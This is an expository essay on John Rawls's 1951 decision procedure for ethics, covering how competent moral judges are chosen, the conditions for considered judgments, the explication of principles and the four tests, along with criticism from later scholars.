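# Rawls's Competent Moral Judges: The 1951 Decision Procedure, Its Critics, and the Certification of AI Judges

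## What question was Rawls's 1951 procedure meant to answer?

John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) is about how people could settle conflicts of interest by reasoning. Rawls (1921–2002) was an American philosopher best known for a later book, *A Theory of Justice* (1971), about how a society should assign rights and advantages to its members. The twenty-one-page paper, published in *The Philosophical Review*, was his first article. In the method he described, one first picks out "competent moral judges" by traits such as intelligence and reasonableness, without looking at the verdicts they reach. One then collects the judgments they make under good conditions and works from these towards general moral principles, which must pass further tests before anyone relies on them.

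### Judgments and principles

A moral judgment, in the simplest case, is a verdict on a particular situation. For Rawls, the situation always involves conflicting interests, where an interest is a need, want or liking for some good. He asks the reader to imagine each interest as a claim that someone brings before an ethical rather than a legal court. A typical judgment has this form: given facts A, B and C and conflicting interests M, N and O, M is to have preference over N and O. The judgment includes no reasons for that preference.

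A principle is a general directive from which such preferences follow. One principle Rawls proposes is that claims to a good should rank by their strength, and that a claim is stronger the more the claimant has the need, want or liking that the good satisfies. Suppose several households claim shares of a small stock of food. "The family that has not eaten for two days comes first" is a judgment on the case. The principle leads to the same verdict and also gives a reason for it, which is that the characteristic that matters in sharing out food is the need for food and not, to use Rawls's example, the number of letters in a claimant's surname. Rawls also speaks of rules, which are less general than principles. A rule is a maxim that records what the principles imply for a common type of case.

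Later writers distinguish judgments from principles a little differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a judgment can be general, as "slavery is unjust" is, and the deeper difference is that judgments express a person's actual moral outlook, while principles are candidate representations of that outlook. Rawls himself wrote in 1974 that people hold considered judgments at every level of generality. But the judgments he collects in 1951 are all verdicts on cases, so the contrast between particular and general is enough to follow that paper.

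### The opening question

Rawls begins by asking whether there is a reasonable decision procedure strong enough, "at least in some cases", to determine which of several competing interests should have preference. He then asks whether rational inquiry can establish that such a procedure exists and that it is reasonable. To answer yes to both questions, he says, one has to describe a procedure and give evidence that it meets certain criteria. He attempts this in the rest of the paper.

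This question is more modest than the paper's title may suggest. In formal logic, a decision procedure is a mechanical routine that settles, in a finite number of steps, whether a formula has some property, such as being provable. Rawls says that there are no mechanical methods for discovering moral principles and that nobody can be certain in advance that reasonable principles exist. He also doesn't need a method that resolves every dispute. He expects ethics to advance piece by piece, as other disciplines do, and success in one limited area would be worthwhile. People make moral judgments about the worth of persons, the justice of actions, and the value of objects and activities, but his principles cover only the justice of actions.

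Rawls also sets aside whether quarrelling people would adopt the method and whether it would calm them if they did, because neither affects whether the method is reasonable.

### What objectivity depends on

Rawls's choice of question rests on a claim about what would make ethics objective. In the first half of the twentieth century, philosophers writing in English had mostly argued about what a moral judgment is. Intuitionists such as G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross held that people can grasp some moral truths without inferring them from anything else. Moore took goodness to be a real but "nonnatural" property, which neither the senses nor the sciences can detect. Emotivists such as A. J. Ayer and C. L. Stevenson replied that moral sentences mainly express the speaker's attitudes and influence the hearer's, and Ayer concluded that they are neither true nor false. On either view, whether ethics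 is objective seems to depend on whether a moral judgment reports a special sort of fact or expresses a feeling.

Rawls writes that the objectivity of moral rules depends on whether there is a reasonable method for validating and invalidating them and the decisions people base on them. It does not depend on whether values exist as ideal entities, whether emotions cause moral judgments, or how many different moral codes the world contains. His model is science, where calling knowledge objective means that a reasonable and reliable method can supply evidence for its propositions. Someone who wants to show that moral rules are objective must therefore produce a reasonable and reliable procedure for deciding between them.

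The intuitionist and the emotivist can both be right about the origin of moral judgments, or both wrong, and Rawls's question would still be open. Rawls considers several possible causes of these judgments, including the intuition of nonnatural characteristics and emotional attitudes with a psychological or social history, and finds them all interesting but irrelevant. Similarly, a chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream. The dream explains why she believes it, but whether the hypothesis is a good one depends on the experiments.

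Rawls treats the variety of moral codes the same way. Codes obviously change across times and places, but he is asking whether anything stays constant in the judgments that competent people make under good conditions. The variety of codes does not rule out such a constant, and a philosopher cannot establish one by analysing concepts. The only way to find out is to formulate principles and test them, and Rawls admits that the seven he offers are a brief beginning.

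*Chapter X. Rawls's Instrumentalism*, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, says that Rawls was impatient with treating such questions as speculative metaphysics, and that he turned their study from linguistic analysis towards decision theory. "Impatient" seems right, but "decision theory" could mislead a reader today, because the term usually refers to the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, and Rawls's 1951 paper contains no utilities or probabilities. He is interested in how one might justify a decision to other people.

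Rawls anticipates one objection to this change of question. A critic might accept that the procedure yields a decision but deny that the decision is justified. Rawls suspects this critic of wanting to deduce the decision from a synthetic a priori proposition, a truth about the world that people can know without experience. Nobody can satisfy that demand, he says, in ethics or anywhere else. This seems a fair answer to someone who wants proof, but it does less to address the worry that an orderly and open-minded procedure could still settle on the wrong principles. A thermometer is reliable if its readings match the temperature, but it is not obvious what the results of a reliable moral procedure are supposed to match. Rawls's wording is unsettled on this point. He writes that the method of science gives evidence that propositions are true, but his parallel clause about ethics omits "true"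 and says that the method decides between rules. Yet elsewhere he writes of judgments that are "most likely to be correct" and of a capacity for knowing right and wrong, so he plainly had not given up the idea that a moral judge can be mistaken.

### The comparison with inductive logic

Much therefore depends on the analogy with inductive logic that Rawls uses to make the procedure respectable. Inductive logic is the study of when evidence supports a belief, and how strongly. A doctor who has seen a drug help three thousand patients of all ages has better reason to expect it to help the next one than a doctor who has seen it help three. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it is hard to say what justifies it. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that any attempt to prove that past experience is a guide to the future must assume its conclusion.

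According to Rawls, students of inductive logic begin without such a proof, from the intuitive judgments people already make in daily life and in science about how credible a claim is given the evidence. From these judgments they try to work out the principles people actually use to weigh evidence. They then ask whether competent investigators would accept the principles once they were stated, and whether the principles help with evidence that had puzzled everyone. When a principle conflicts with a settled habit of appraising evidence, it counts in the principle's favour if the habit comes to look mistaken.

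Rawls proposes that ethics proceed in the same way. The student of induction takes a proposition together with the evidence and asks how far we ought to consider it true. The student of ethics takes a proposed line of conduct, the situation and the interests it affects, and asks whether we ought to carry it out. Both questions contain an "ought" because the study of good reasoning, like ethics, is concerned with standards. Standards of evidence can't be observed either, yet few people infer from this that weighing evidence is a matter of taste. Philosophers now call this kind of reply an argument from companions in guilt, meaning that if the complaint against ethics were sound, it would count equally against something the critic is unwilling to give up.

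Rawls draws a conditional conclusion from the analogy. If people have a capacity for knowing right and wrong, as they have for knowing true and false, then his method is a likely way to determine when they possess that knowledge. He says that the development of science is evidence that people can know true and false, and that the actual formulation of satisfactory ethical principles would be evidence that they can know right and wrong. This is reasonable, but in 1951 science had a long record and the corresponding record in ethics had hardly begun.

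Ethics also differs from inductive logic in a way that Rawls does not discuss. People who weigh evidence badly tend to find out when something they built on their conclusions fails, such as a bridge. No equally plain event shows that a moral principle is mistaken. Every test Rawls proposes for principles depends at some point on what competent judges accept after reflection, so the choice of those judges matters more than any comparable choice in inductive logic.

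### Where the paper came from

Part of Rawls's Princeton doctoral dissertation became the basis of the 1951 paper, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*. The subtitle of the dissertation, *A Study in the Grounds of Ethical Knowledge* (1950), gives its subject as judgments on the moral worth of character, which appear in the paper only as an example. In the dissertation, Rawls turned away from the influential programme of analysing what moral concepts mean and tried to characterise a general method of moral decision making. He kept to this approach in the paper, where he states that he is not inquiring into the meaning of ethical words or what speakers intend to assert by them.

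Scholars differ on what influenced Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasizes Norman Malcolm, the first of several followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein who were Rawls's friends and mentors. From Malcolm, Rawls learned to avoid metaphysical controversies where he could. Andrius Gališanka, who worked through Rawls's private papers in the Harvard archives, traces Rawls's approach to logical positivism, the movement that took science as the model of knowledge and dismissed most metaphysics as meaningless. On his reading, Rawls treated ethical judgments as data and looked for principles that would account for them as scientific laws account for observations. This claim is surprising because the positivists are reputed to have made political philosophy impossible, and Ayer's emotivism came out of the same movement.

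The published paper gives Gališanka a good deal of support. Rawls calls the search for fitting principles an empirical inquiry, and he compares one of his tests to the demand that a scientific theory predict previously unknown facts. Still, his main comparison is with the rules for weighing evidence, and "data and laws" captures only part of that. *John Rawls* (2022), a review of Gališanka's book in the *Journal of the History of Philosophy*, describes its method as archival research combined with speculation and says that Gališanka overreached his expertise, but it finds chapters two to four informative and criticizes the last chapters more sharply. The two accounts of influence are compatible, since the young Rawls could have learned to avoid metaphysics from Malcolm and to admire scientific method from the positivists.

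### The procedure in outline

Stripped of detail, what Rawls recommends comes to five steps.

1. Choose the judges by their intelligence, knowledge, reasonableness and sympathetic knowledge of human interests, whatever verdicts they give.
2. Filter their judgments, and keep only those they made under conditions that exclude common sources of error, such as fear or the prospect of gain. These are the considered judgments.
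3. Find principles that fit, meaning principles that would yield the same verdicts if someone applied them consciously to the same cases.
4. Test the principles further, because fit with the considered judgments is only the first of four tests.
5. Use the principles that pass to justify decisions on particular cases.

Rawls says that this order is the order of justification "stated in reverse". Someone defending a decision starts from the last step and shows that, given the facts and the conflicting interests, principles of justice would yield it. If the questioner is not satisfied, the defender shows that the principles pass the tests. The defender turns to the judges only if the questioner presses further, and can then ask whether anyone would really prefer the judgments of people who were ignorant of the facts or under emotional duress. A questioner who still objects will meet the same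 difficulty over the rules of evidence.

Rawls's procedure later developed into the method now called reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises moral judgments and principles in light of each other until they agree. In its "wide" form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as standard, the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from outside the question at issue.

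## Who counts as a competent moral judge, and which judgments count?

Rawls spends about six pages of the paper on choosing his evidence. He selects judgments as well as judges, because a sensible person can still give a poor verdict when frightened or badly informed.

### The four marks of competence

A competent moral judge needs enough of all four characteristics on Rawls's list, so high intelligence does not make up for a closed mind. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls does not say exactly how much of each is enough, though he allows that more precise definitions are possible.

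Rawls requires a competent judge to have only normal intelligence, meaning the ability that intelligence tests are supposed to measure. He requires no more because he assumes that people of normal intelligence can have moral insight, as brilliant people can. He doesn't argue for this assumption, but it is plausible for the everyday quarrels he has in mind. Because a competent judge needs no special training in logic or mathematics, Rawls later insists that the principles be expressible in ordinary language, in a form that an average competent person can understand.

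Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, considers a much stricter rule that judges must know nearly every moral philosophy, so that no sensible view is left out. He thinks hardly anyone could meet it. Dividing the work among specialists would take an impractically large panel and make agreement harder, and judges with that much learning would no longer be the ordinary people Rawls wants.

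Rawls requires a judge to know what an average intelligent person knows about the world and the usual consequences of common actions, and also to know the particular facts of each case. Someone deciding which of two farmers may draw water from a shared well in a dry summer should know that wells run low in droughts and find out how much water is in this one.

Reasonableness is harder to define, and Rawls gives four tests for it. A reasonable person is willing to use the standards of inductive logic to decide what to believe, so he does not accept a rumour about one of the farmers just because he dislikes the man. When he faces a moral question, he tends to look for reasons for and against each course of action. He wants to consider questions with an open mind, so although he may start with a firm opinion, he is always willing to reconsider it when discussion brings up new evidence or reasons.

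The remaining test of reasonableness is about self-knowledge. A reasonable person knows, or tries to know, his own emotional, intellectual and moral leanings, and makes a conscientious effort to allow for them. Rawls thinks a person can fail this test either by believing that his sincere efforts have freed him from prejudice, or by being so sure that prejudice will decide the matter in the end that he stops resisting it.

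Rawls distinguishes sympathetic knowledge from knowledge of facts. A person may know that night workers sleep badly, and even know the medical consequences, with little idea of how much a night worker wants a quiet afternoon. Direct experience is the first kind of evidence of sympathetic knowledge. The more goods a judge has enjoyed, the more of the competing interests she can appreciate from experience.

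Since nobody can know every interest directly, Rawls also requires a judge to be able and eager to appraise unfamiliar interests by imagination. Suppose a woman with no religious beliefs has to weigh a colleague's claim to a day off for worship. She must work out what the day means to people who worship, rather than value it at what it would be worth to her.

Finally, the judge must be able and willing to consider all the conflicting interests, together with the facts, and appraise each interest as carefully as if it were her own. She asks what she would think just if each interest were as much hers as it is someone else's, and then decides as her sense of justice requires.

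A judge who examines every claim with equal care can still give some claims less weight than others. Rawls also doesn't tell her to choose whatever produces the most overall well-being, as a utilitarian would. He leaves the final step to her sense of justice, so both utilitarians and their opponents can qualify. The requirement of equal care does exclude someone who refuses to imagine a servant's interests, and a critic could say that this exclusion already expresses a moral view.

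Rawls's list doesn't require good conduct. He wants people who judge well, so someone who decides other people's disputes scrupulously but cheats at cards would apparently qualify. Rawls also doesn't require religious belief, philosophical training or public office.

### Why Rawls chose these marks

Rawls says he did not choose the marks arbitrarily, because experience shows that we cannot reasonably expect a person who lacks such characteristics to come to know something. Every kind of inquiry requires intelligence, and people who already know a good deal are more likely to find out more. A good investigator also needs what Rawls calls intellectual virtues, which are habits of mind such as openness to evidence.

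Rawls calls the habits involved in sympathetic knowledge the "virtues of moral insight". If moral insight exists, these habits provide the conditions in which it is most likely to work, but they don't define what it is or what a person who has it will conclude.

Rawls is a little more cautious about the habits of sympathy than about the intellectual virtues. He says that people find that the intellectual virtues help inquiry succeed, but only that they believe the habits of sympathy are necessary for fair decisions. This caution seems right, because one can check whether careful investigators do better than careless ones by seeing whose predictions come true, but checking whether sympathetic judges decide more fairly requires some way to recognise a fair decision. Even if Rawls is right about all four marks, they are necessary for knowledge but don't guarantee it, so a competent judge can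 still be wrong.

Rawls contrasts this choice with the way ideologies choose their judges. An ideology, in his sense, claims that some race, social class or institutional group has a monopoly on the knowledge of truth and justice. Its adherents define competence by racial or social characteristics that have no known connection with coming to know anything. Rawls names no examples, but a doctrine that only members of a certain party can see what justice requires would fit his description, and its followers could dismiss an outsider's argument without considering it.

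Rawls's marks of a competent judge differ from an ideology's in two ways. They have some connection with finding things out, and they "can and often do belong", at least to some degree, to people everywhere. An ideologue might reply that belonging to the favoured class does help a person know about justice, because people who have suffered an injustice understand it better. Rawls can accept part of this, because direct experience of an interest counts in a judge's favour under the sympathy mark. A person who has been poor therefore has an advantage in judging claims that arise from poverty. But the advantage comes from her experience, and others can make up some of the difference by imagination.

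Rawls worried about what happens when people judge an argument by who is making it. Baranowski, in *How to Do Things with Justice*, describes Rawls's fear of a constitutional state that is only a facade, in which large property owners control politics through campaign funds and the news media. Citizens of such a state might begin to doubt whether other people's beliefs are sincere, as well as debating whether they are valid. They would suspect that talk of the common good was disguised self-interest, and moral reasoning would break down. Judges chosen for traits unrelated to class or party would give these citizens less reason for suspicion, although they would still have to agree on who has those traits.

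People may find it hard to agree on who is competent, because Rawls's criteria are vague. He admits that any group would probably include some people we could not classify. But he says we recognise competent judges in everyday life. We call them "reasonable" or "impartial", and we want them to decide any case in which our own interests are at stake. He counts only those who meet the criteria beyond reasonable doubt as competent moral judges, which excludes the borderline people.

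This is a good answer to the worry about borderline cases. A doctor can study the effects of old age without deciding exactly when a person becomes old, as long as she has enough patients who are plainly old. But Rawls doesn't say who should apply the tests. People who disagree strongly about a moral question may also disagree about which of them has an open mind, since an opponent's firmness can easily look like obstinacy. His everyday test is most convincing when we choose a judge before we know what the dispute will be.

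### The seven conditions on a judgment

Rawls lists seven conditions that a competent person's verdict must meet before it counts as a considered judgment.

The first two conditions deal with fear and self-interest. The judge must be immune from all reasonably foreseeable consequences of the judgment. For example, he must not face punishment for deciding one way rather than the other. He must also, as far as possible, not stand to gain from the decision in any immediate and personal way. Rawls excludes judgments in which a person has to weigh his own interests, because fear and partiality are known obstacles to finding what is just.

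The immunity condition is very strict if taken literally. A father who settles a quarrel between his children would fail it, because having to live with the child who lost is a reasonably foreseeable consequence. Rawls softens the rule about gain with "so far as possible", but not the rule about immunity. Since he also says he wants judgments people make from day to day, he presumably means consequences serious enough to influence the verdict, such as punishment.

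The third condition requires that the case involve an actual conflict of interests, so judgments about hypothetical cases don't count. Rawls also prefers cases that are not especially difficult and are likely to arise in ordinary life. He wants judgments that people made while trying to settle familiar problems they have had a chance to reflect on.

The fourth condition is that, before the verdict, the judge has inquired carefully into the facts and everyone concerned has had a fair opportunity to state their side. Rawls's reason is that a person who doesn't know the relevant facts can reach a just decision only by chance. He gives no separate reason for hearing each side, but it is an obvious way to learn facts the judge would otherwise miss, including how much each side cares about what it is claiming.

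Fifth, the person making the judgment must feel certain of it. Rawls calls this feeling certitude and distinguishes it from certainty, which he defines as a logical relation between a proposition and its evidence. A gambler can feel sure of the next card when the evidence doesn't make it certain. Rawls includes this condition because he thinks it more useful to study judgments that seem correct to the people who make them than judgments that even those people find wrong or confused. He doesn't claim that feeling sure makes a person right.

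The sixth condition is stability. There must be evidence that competent judges at other times and places have given the same judgment on cases with similar relevant facts and competing interests. Rawls says it seems unreasonable to have any confidence that a judgment is correct if competent people disagree about it. He asks for agreement "by and large", which Alican takes to mean that all or nearly all competent judges agree.

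Stability is unusual among Rawls's conditions because one judge cannot meet it alone. A judge can avoid conflicts of interest and study the facts, but her verdict becomes a considered judgment only if other competent people decide similar cases the same way. Alican introduces the term "sensible moral judgment" for a judgment that meets all of Rawls's conditions except stability.

The last condition is that the judgment must be intuitive with respect to ethical principles, meaning that the judge did not, as far as introspection can show, reach it by consciously and systematically applying them. The judgment need not be impulsive or instinctive. The judge may have investigated the facts thoroughly, thought about the effects of different decisions, and even applied a common-sense rule such as "promises ought to be kept". Rawls plans to test principles against these judgments, and he says that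 nobody can honestly test a principle against verdicts that came from using it.

This last rule serves the design of the test, whereas most of the others are meant to improve the verdict. Rawls says that his conditions, apart from those needed to prevent circularity, select the judgments that most likely came from a competent judge's habits of thought and imagination. A frightened judge's verdict, for example, may have come from her fear even if her habits are excellent.

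### Five people judge a dispute

Suppose a nurse who works nights lives next door to a pianist preparing for an audition. He practises from one until four every afternoon, when she is trying to sleep. He can't afford a studio, and their neighbours can't find a timetable that suits them both. Rawls requires considered judgments to be about actual disputes, so this invented one can't supply any, but it can show how the conditions work.

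Five neighbours offer a verdict.

| Neighbour | How the neighbour judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | She hears both sides, checks the nurse's working hours and listens through the wall. She has nothing to gain or fear. She decides for the nurse and feels sure. | Her judgment meets every condition except stability, which still needs checking. |
| Frank | He also decides for the nurse. He made up his mind about musicians years ago and refuses to listen to the pianist's reasons. | Frank is not a competent judge, because he does not have an open mind. |
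| Olive | She is normally careful and fair, and she decides for the nurse. She hopes to rent the pianist's flat if he moves out. | Olive is competent, but this judgment fails because she stands to gain. |
| Desmond | He hears both sides and decides for the pianist by working out which arrangement would produce the most happiness overall. | Desmond is competent, but his judgment fails because he consciously applied an ethical principle. |
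| Petra | She hears both sides and leans towards the pianist, but says that she could easily have gone the other way. | Petra is competent, but her judgment fails because she lacks certitude. |

Frank's judgment doesn't count, even though he reaches the same verdict as Ruth, and it wouldn't have counted if he had decided for the pianist. Rawls excludes him because of how he handles evidence and reasons. Olive's judgment is excluded because she has a personal stake in this dispute. She is still a competent judge and can contribute a considered judgment on the next dispute if she has nothing to gain from it. Frank won't qualify as a competent judge in any dispute until he changes his habits.

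Rawls excludes Desmond's verdict because Desmond obtained it from the greatest-happiness principle. If someone later proposes that principle and checks whether it fits the judgments of competent people, his verdict is bound to fit. Rawls is not criticising Desmond's reasoning, and Desmond perhaps thought harder than anyone else. If he had instead decided for the nurse because the pianist once promised to keep the afternoons quiet, his judgment could have counted, since Rawls allows the use of a common-sense rule about promises.

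Small changes would exclude Ruth's judgment too. If her landlord were the pianist's uncle and had threatened to evict her, she would no longer be immune from the consequences. If she had decided after talking only to the nurse, she would not have given everyone concerned a fair hearing. She would still be a competent judge in both versions, at least if the lapse was not typical of her.

Only Ruth's judgment is left, and it still has to pass the test of stability. Suppose thirty competent judges in other towns have dealt with similar disputes between a sleeper and a musician, and all or nearly all of them preferred the sleeper. If their judgments also meet the other conditions, then Ruth's and theirs all count as considered judgments. Rawls doesn't say exactly how many judges must agree, so it isn't clear whether twenty-two of the thirty would be enough.

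Rawls does describe a case that plainly fails the stability test. A third of the competent judges decide one way, a third decide the opposite way, and the rest say they do not know how to decide. With thirty judges, that would be ten for the sleeper, ten for the musician and ten undecided. Rawls says that none of these judgments is stable, so none is a considered judgment. Ruth's verdict would not count, even though she did everything right and other competent judges agree with her. The result would be the same if competent judges favoured the sleeper one day and the musician the next.

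A split like this means that nobody can use Ruth's verdict as evidence for a principle, though the dispute may still have a right answer and she may have found it. The split may also disappear on closer inspection. Perhaps the judges who favoured the musician were dealing with professionals, while the others were dealing with hobbyists. The cases would then differ in a relevant fact, and there may be two stable judgments where there seemed to be none. But somebody has to decide which facts are relevant, and Rawls doesn't explain what to do if competent judges disagree about that too.

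### What the filter discards

Rawls's conditions exclude a large part of what people usually call moral thinking. They rule out all hypothetical cases, including the imaginary rescues and shipwrecks that philosophers use to separate considerations that normally occur together. Rawls keeps to this preference when he illustrates his principles later in the paper, choosing freedom of speech and thought over an imaginary example because moralists, jurists and others have discussed it and reached what seems to be a well-established result.

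Rawls's restriction to real cases has some merit. People who answer a question about an imaginary shipwreck have usually never faced anything like it, and there are no witnesses to correct their account of the facts. The drawback is that ordinary cases often involve several considerations at once. If the person who needs a good most is usually also the person who has waited longest, everyday verdicts may not show whether need or waiting decided the matter. An imaginary case can easily separate the two, but Rawls has to find a real case that does so.

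Rawls also excludes hesitant verdicts. "Probably the nurse, but I'm not sure" doesn't count, although in other fields a well-informed person's tentative opinion is often useful. The certitude condition also fits a little awkwardly with the marks of reasonableness, because someone who looks for reasons on both sides and watches for her own prejudices will sometimes be less sure than someone who does neither. Frank's certitude doesn't help him, because he has already failed as a judge, but among competent judges the condition still favours the more confident ones. The stability condition partly corrects for this, since a verdict held with misplaced confidence is unlikely to match those of competent judges elsewhere.

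The certitude and stability conditions also exclude most verdicts on hard cases, because such cases tend to leave some judges unsure and divide the rest. Rawls says only that he prefers to avoid hard cases.

The largest loss comes from the stability condition, which excludes every question on which competent judges disagree. Some writers regard this exclusion as an advantage. O'Neil's *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* argues that Rawls relies on judgments about which there is a consensus, not on intuitions as such, and that an appeal to moral consensus is inescapable at some point. On this view, the stability condition separates Rawls's evidence from one person's strong feelings.

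Alican thinks that requiring competent judges to agree excludes too many judgments. His example of a judgment that nearly all competent people would accept is that parents should not hire assassins to kill their children to get them out of the house, but people don't need philosophy to settle that. When they do want help, as with abortion, competent judges disagree, so the procedure excludes their judgments. He says the same of the choice between social welfare and laissez-faire, on which economists and lawmakers differ without seeming to violate any of Rawls's other requirements. The richer the set of judgments one hopes to start from, the less likely it is that everyone will agree on them. Alican concludes that the procedure can justify some principles but probably not many useful ones.

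He is right about abortion and economic policy, which the 1951 conditions exclude as long as competent people disagree about them. But the assassins are a poor example of what the conditions let in. Rawls prefers conflicts that are likely to arise in ordinary life, and he expects to find considered judgments in common-sense morality and in parts of legal procedure. It is easy to judge that a hungry family should get food before a well-fed one, but that judgment counts against any principle that would give the food to whoever arrived first or shouted loudest. Together, many such easy judgments about different goods and claims could rule out a lot of principles.

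One defence of Rawls that Alican considers is that the agreed judgments are basic ones, such as "murder is wrong", from which people derive their views on particular cases. He answers that basic judgments are too thin to support principles, because people who agree on them can still derive opposite conclusions. This is true, but Rawls's 1951 procedure collects verdicts on particular cases, not general judgments like "murder is wrong".

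It remains uncertain whether the agreed verdicts are numerous and varied enough to yield principles that help with disputed questions. Gališanka, in *John Rawls*, calls it contestable that all reasonable persons agree on enough political judgments to yield a conception of justice. Rawls offers no survey of such judgments in 1951, though he does not expect them to settle hard questions by themselves. He hopes to find principles by studying the easier cases and then to see whether those principles can resolve the harder ones, such as the problem of punishment, in a way that nearly all competent judges can accept.

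## How are principles drawn from the judgments and then tested?

After choosing the judges and filtering their verdicts, Rawls looks for general principles that would lead to the same verdicts. He calls a set of such principles an explication. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the same word in 1950 for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. Rawls wants directives that an ordinary person can apply to a dispute, rather than a more exact concept.

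### What an explication is

Suppose a group of competent judges has settled a series of everyday disputes without consciously using ethical principles. Someone then writes down a set of principles, and another competent person applies them intelligently and consistently to the same disputes. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* calls the principles an explication of the group's judgments if this person's verdicts match the group's in every case.

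In simple notation, let R be the range, meaning the cases whose verdicts the principles should reproduce. Let J(c) be the considered verdict on case c, and let P(c) be the verdict that the principles P yield on it. Then P is a satisfactory explication over R if

P(c) = J(c) for every case c in R.

Anyone who proposes an explication has to state precisely which judgments it covers. A modest one might cover only judgments about noise disputes between neighbours. Rawls eventually aims to explicate all the considered judgments of competent judges, including those that have become part of common-sense morality and legal procedure.

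The test compares only verdicts. Since a considered judgment includes no reasons, principles can match every judgment of a group even if nobody in the group thought of those principles. For the same reason, an explication is not an analysis of what words such as "just" mean or of what speakers intend to assert by using them. Two judges could disagree completely about the meaning of "unjust" and still prefer the same interest in every dispute.

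An explication is also not a theory of what caused the judgments, a question Rawls has set aside. He allows only that a person who consciously adopted the principles could reach the same verdicts because of them. Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila (2013), in *The Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls*, compare this with the covering-law model of explanation, in which a scientist explains an event by deducing it from a general law and the circumstances. The difference is that Rawls doesn't offer his principles as actual causes.

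According to Rawls, a critic can show that an explication is unsatisfactory only by finding a case in the range on which competent judges have a considered judgment and the principles yield either no verdict or a conflicting one. In the notation, P(c) is missing or P(c) ≠ J(c). Finding the principles cold, or disliking the philosopher who proposed them, does not count against the explication. Neither does a verdict that a judge gave in anger, because it isn't a considered judgment.

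Rawls requires the principles to be general directives in ordinary language, and he prefers an explication with fewer principles when other things are equal. Otherwise, someone could match the verdicts in two hundred disputes by writing two hundred principles, each of which names the parties to one dispute and the winner. Those principles would be useless for deciding any new dispute. Rawls admits that simplicity is hard to define precisely. He also wants the explication to be comprehensive, so nobody can make it simple by leaving out the awkward cases.

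Two short sets of principles might fit the same verdicts but differ on cases that nobody has judged yet. Alican asks whether one reasonable procedure could support conflicting principles equally well, which would make the choice between them arbitrary. Rawls doesn't discuss such ties. A new case on which the two sets differ could break the tie, but only if competent judges agree about it.

A comprehensive explication would express the constant element that Rawls hopes to find in competent people's judgments. He suggests that researchers may have to believe this element exists in order to find it, because anyone who doubts this is unlikely to make the great effort required. This is sensible advice for a researcher, but not evidence that the search will succeed.

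Rawls also gives no instructions for getting from the verdicts to the principles. Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila find this surprising because he calls explication a heuristic device, meaning an aid to discovery. They use an example from Aristotle to show how the step might go. A trainer gives each athlete the amount of food that suits that athlete, neither too much nor too little. Aristotle generalises from decisions like these that a master of any art avoids excess and deficiency and aims at what is intermediate for the person concerned.

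### The four tests

Rawls treats principles that fit the considered judgments as only promising candidates for reasonable principles. He presumes that, if reasonable principles exist, a satisfactory explication of all considered judgments will at least approximate them. He applies four tests to find out whether a principle is justifiable, and he counts it as reasonable to the extent that it passes them jointly. He calls a decision on a particular case rational if a justifiable principle would yield it, even if the person who made it did not have the principle in mind.

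Rawls first tests principles by whether they fit the considered judgments. Those judgments come from many people and cover many kinds of case, so he expects individual leanings to cancel out, and he has more confidence in principles that fit them than in principles that one person makes up. He supports this by arguing that hardly anyone would trust principles because they matched the verdicts of people under severe emotional or physical duress. But leanings cancel out only if they differ from judge to judge, so principles that fit the judgments will also contain any prejudice that all the judges share. R. M. Hare later raised the broader objection that fitting people's judgments proves nothing about right and wrong.

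In the test of acceptance, competent judges openly discuss and criticise the principle itself, think it over and compare it with their own considered judgments. Rawls wants to know whether they can freely agree to it. A principle can fit people's verdicts and still fail this test, because people sometimes disown a pattern in their own behaviour when someone points it out. A teacher may learn that she has always called on the confident pupils first and decide at once that this is no way to run a class. The test's weak point is that Rawls asks only for a *capacity* to become accepted and sets no deadline. If judges reject a principle today, its supporters can always say that judges will accept it later.

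Rawls then turns to hard cases. A justifiable principle should settle existing disagreements and new difficulties in a way that all or nearly all competent judges find acceptable after discussion. This test makes it harder to justify a principle by tailoring it to past verdicts, and Alican thinks Rawls probably included it for that reason. Hard cases have no agreed verdict for the principle to match, so the judges have to look at the principle's result and decide whether they can accept it. Their opinion is therefore less independent of the principle than the verdicts used to test fit.

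Rawls's example of a hard case is punishment. *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) addresses the conflict between people who justify punishment by its good effects and people who justify it by the offender's guilt. Rawls argued that good effects justify having the institution, while guilt under its rules justifies punishing a particular person. Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila read this as a synthesis that keeps both views in a modified form. Rawls had this kind of result in mind in 1951, though it is unclear whether nearly all competent judges would accept it.

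### When a principle overrules a judgment

In the remaining test, a principle conflicts with some of the considered judgments, and the judges decide whether to give up the principle or those judgments. The principle passes if they feel, on reflection, that the judgments were mistaken.

In Rawls's example, competent people often think badly of someone for a characteristic that would have been the same even if he had chosen differently. Suppose a committee thinks less of a colleague for blushing and stumbling over his words in front of strangers, and a member points out the rule that nobody should be morally condemned for such a trait. Rawls says that people in this position will frequently accept the rule and withdraw their judgment.

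Rawls would like the mistake to have an explanation, though he doesn't insist on one. The judges may have held a false belief about the facts, such as that the colleague could stop blushing if he tried, or they may have had a narrow bias. Such an explanation makes it less likely that they have given in to a clever argument.

This test seems to contradict what Rawls says about refuting an explication. A conflicting considered judgment is supposed to show that the explication is unsatisfactory, yet here the same conflict can count in the principle's favour. His wording suggests how to reconcile the two, because he speaks of principles altering "what we think to be our considered judgments". Certitude is one of his conditions for a considered judgment, so a verdict the judges no longer feel sure of stops being one and can't count against the principle. Their new verdict isn't evidence for the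 principle either, since they reached it by consciously applying the principle.

A stubborn theorist could abuse this power to keep any principle by declaring every contrary judgment mistaken. Rawls limits the danger by leaving the decision to the judges, who must come to feel the mistake themselves. He also says that the best way to discover confusions in the judgments is to compare them with principles that pass his other tests, so a principle that does poorly on those tests has little authority to correct anyone. And he speaks of a principle prevailing against a subclass of the judgments, though he doesn't say how large the subclass may be.

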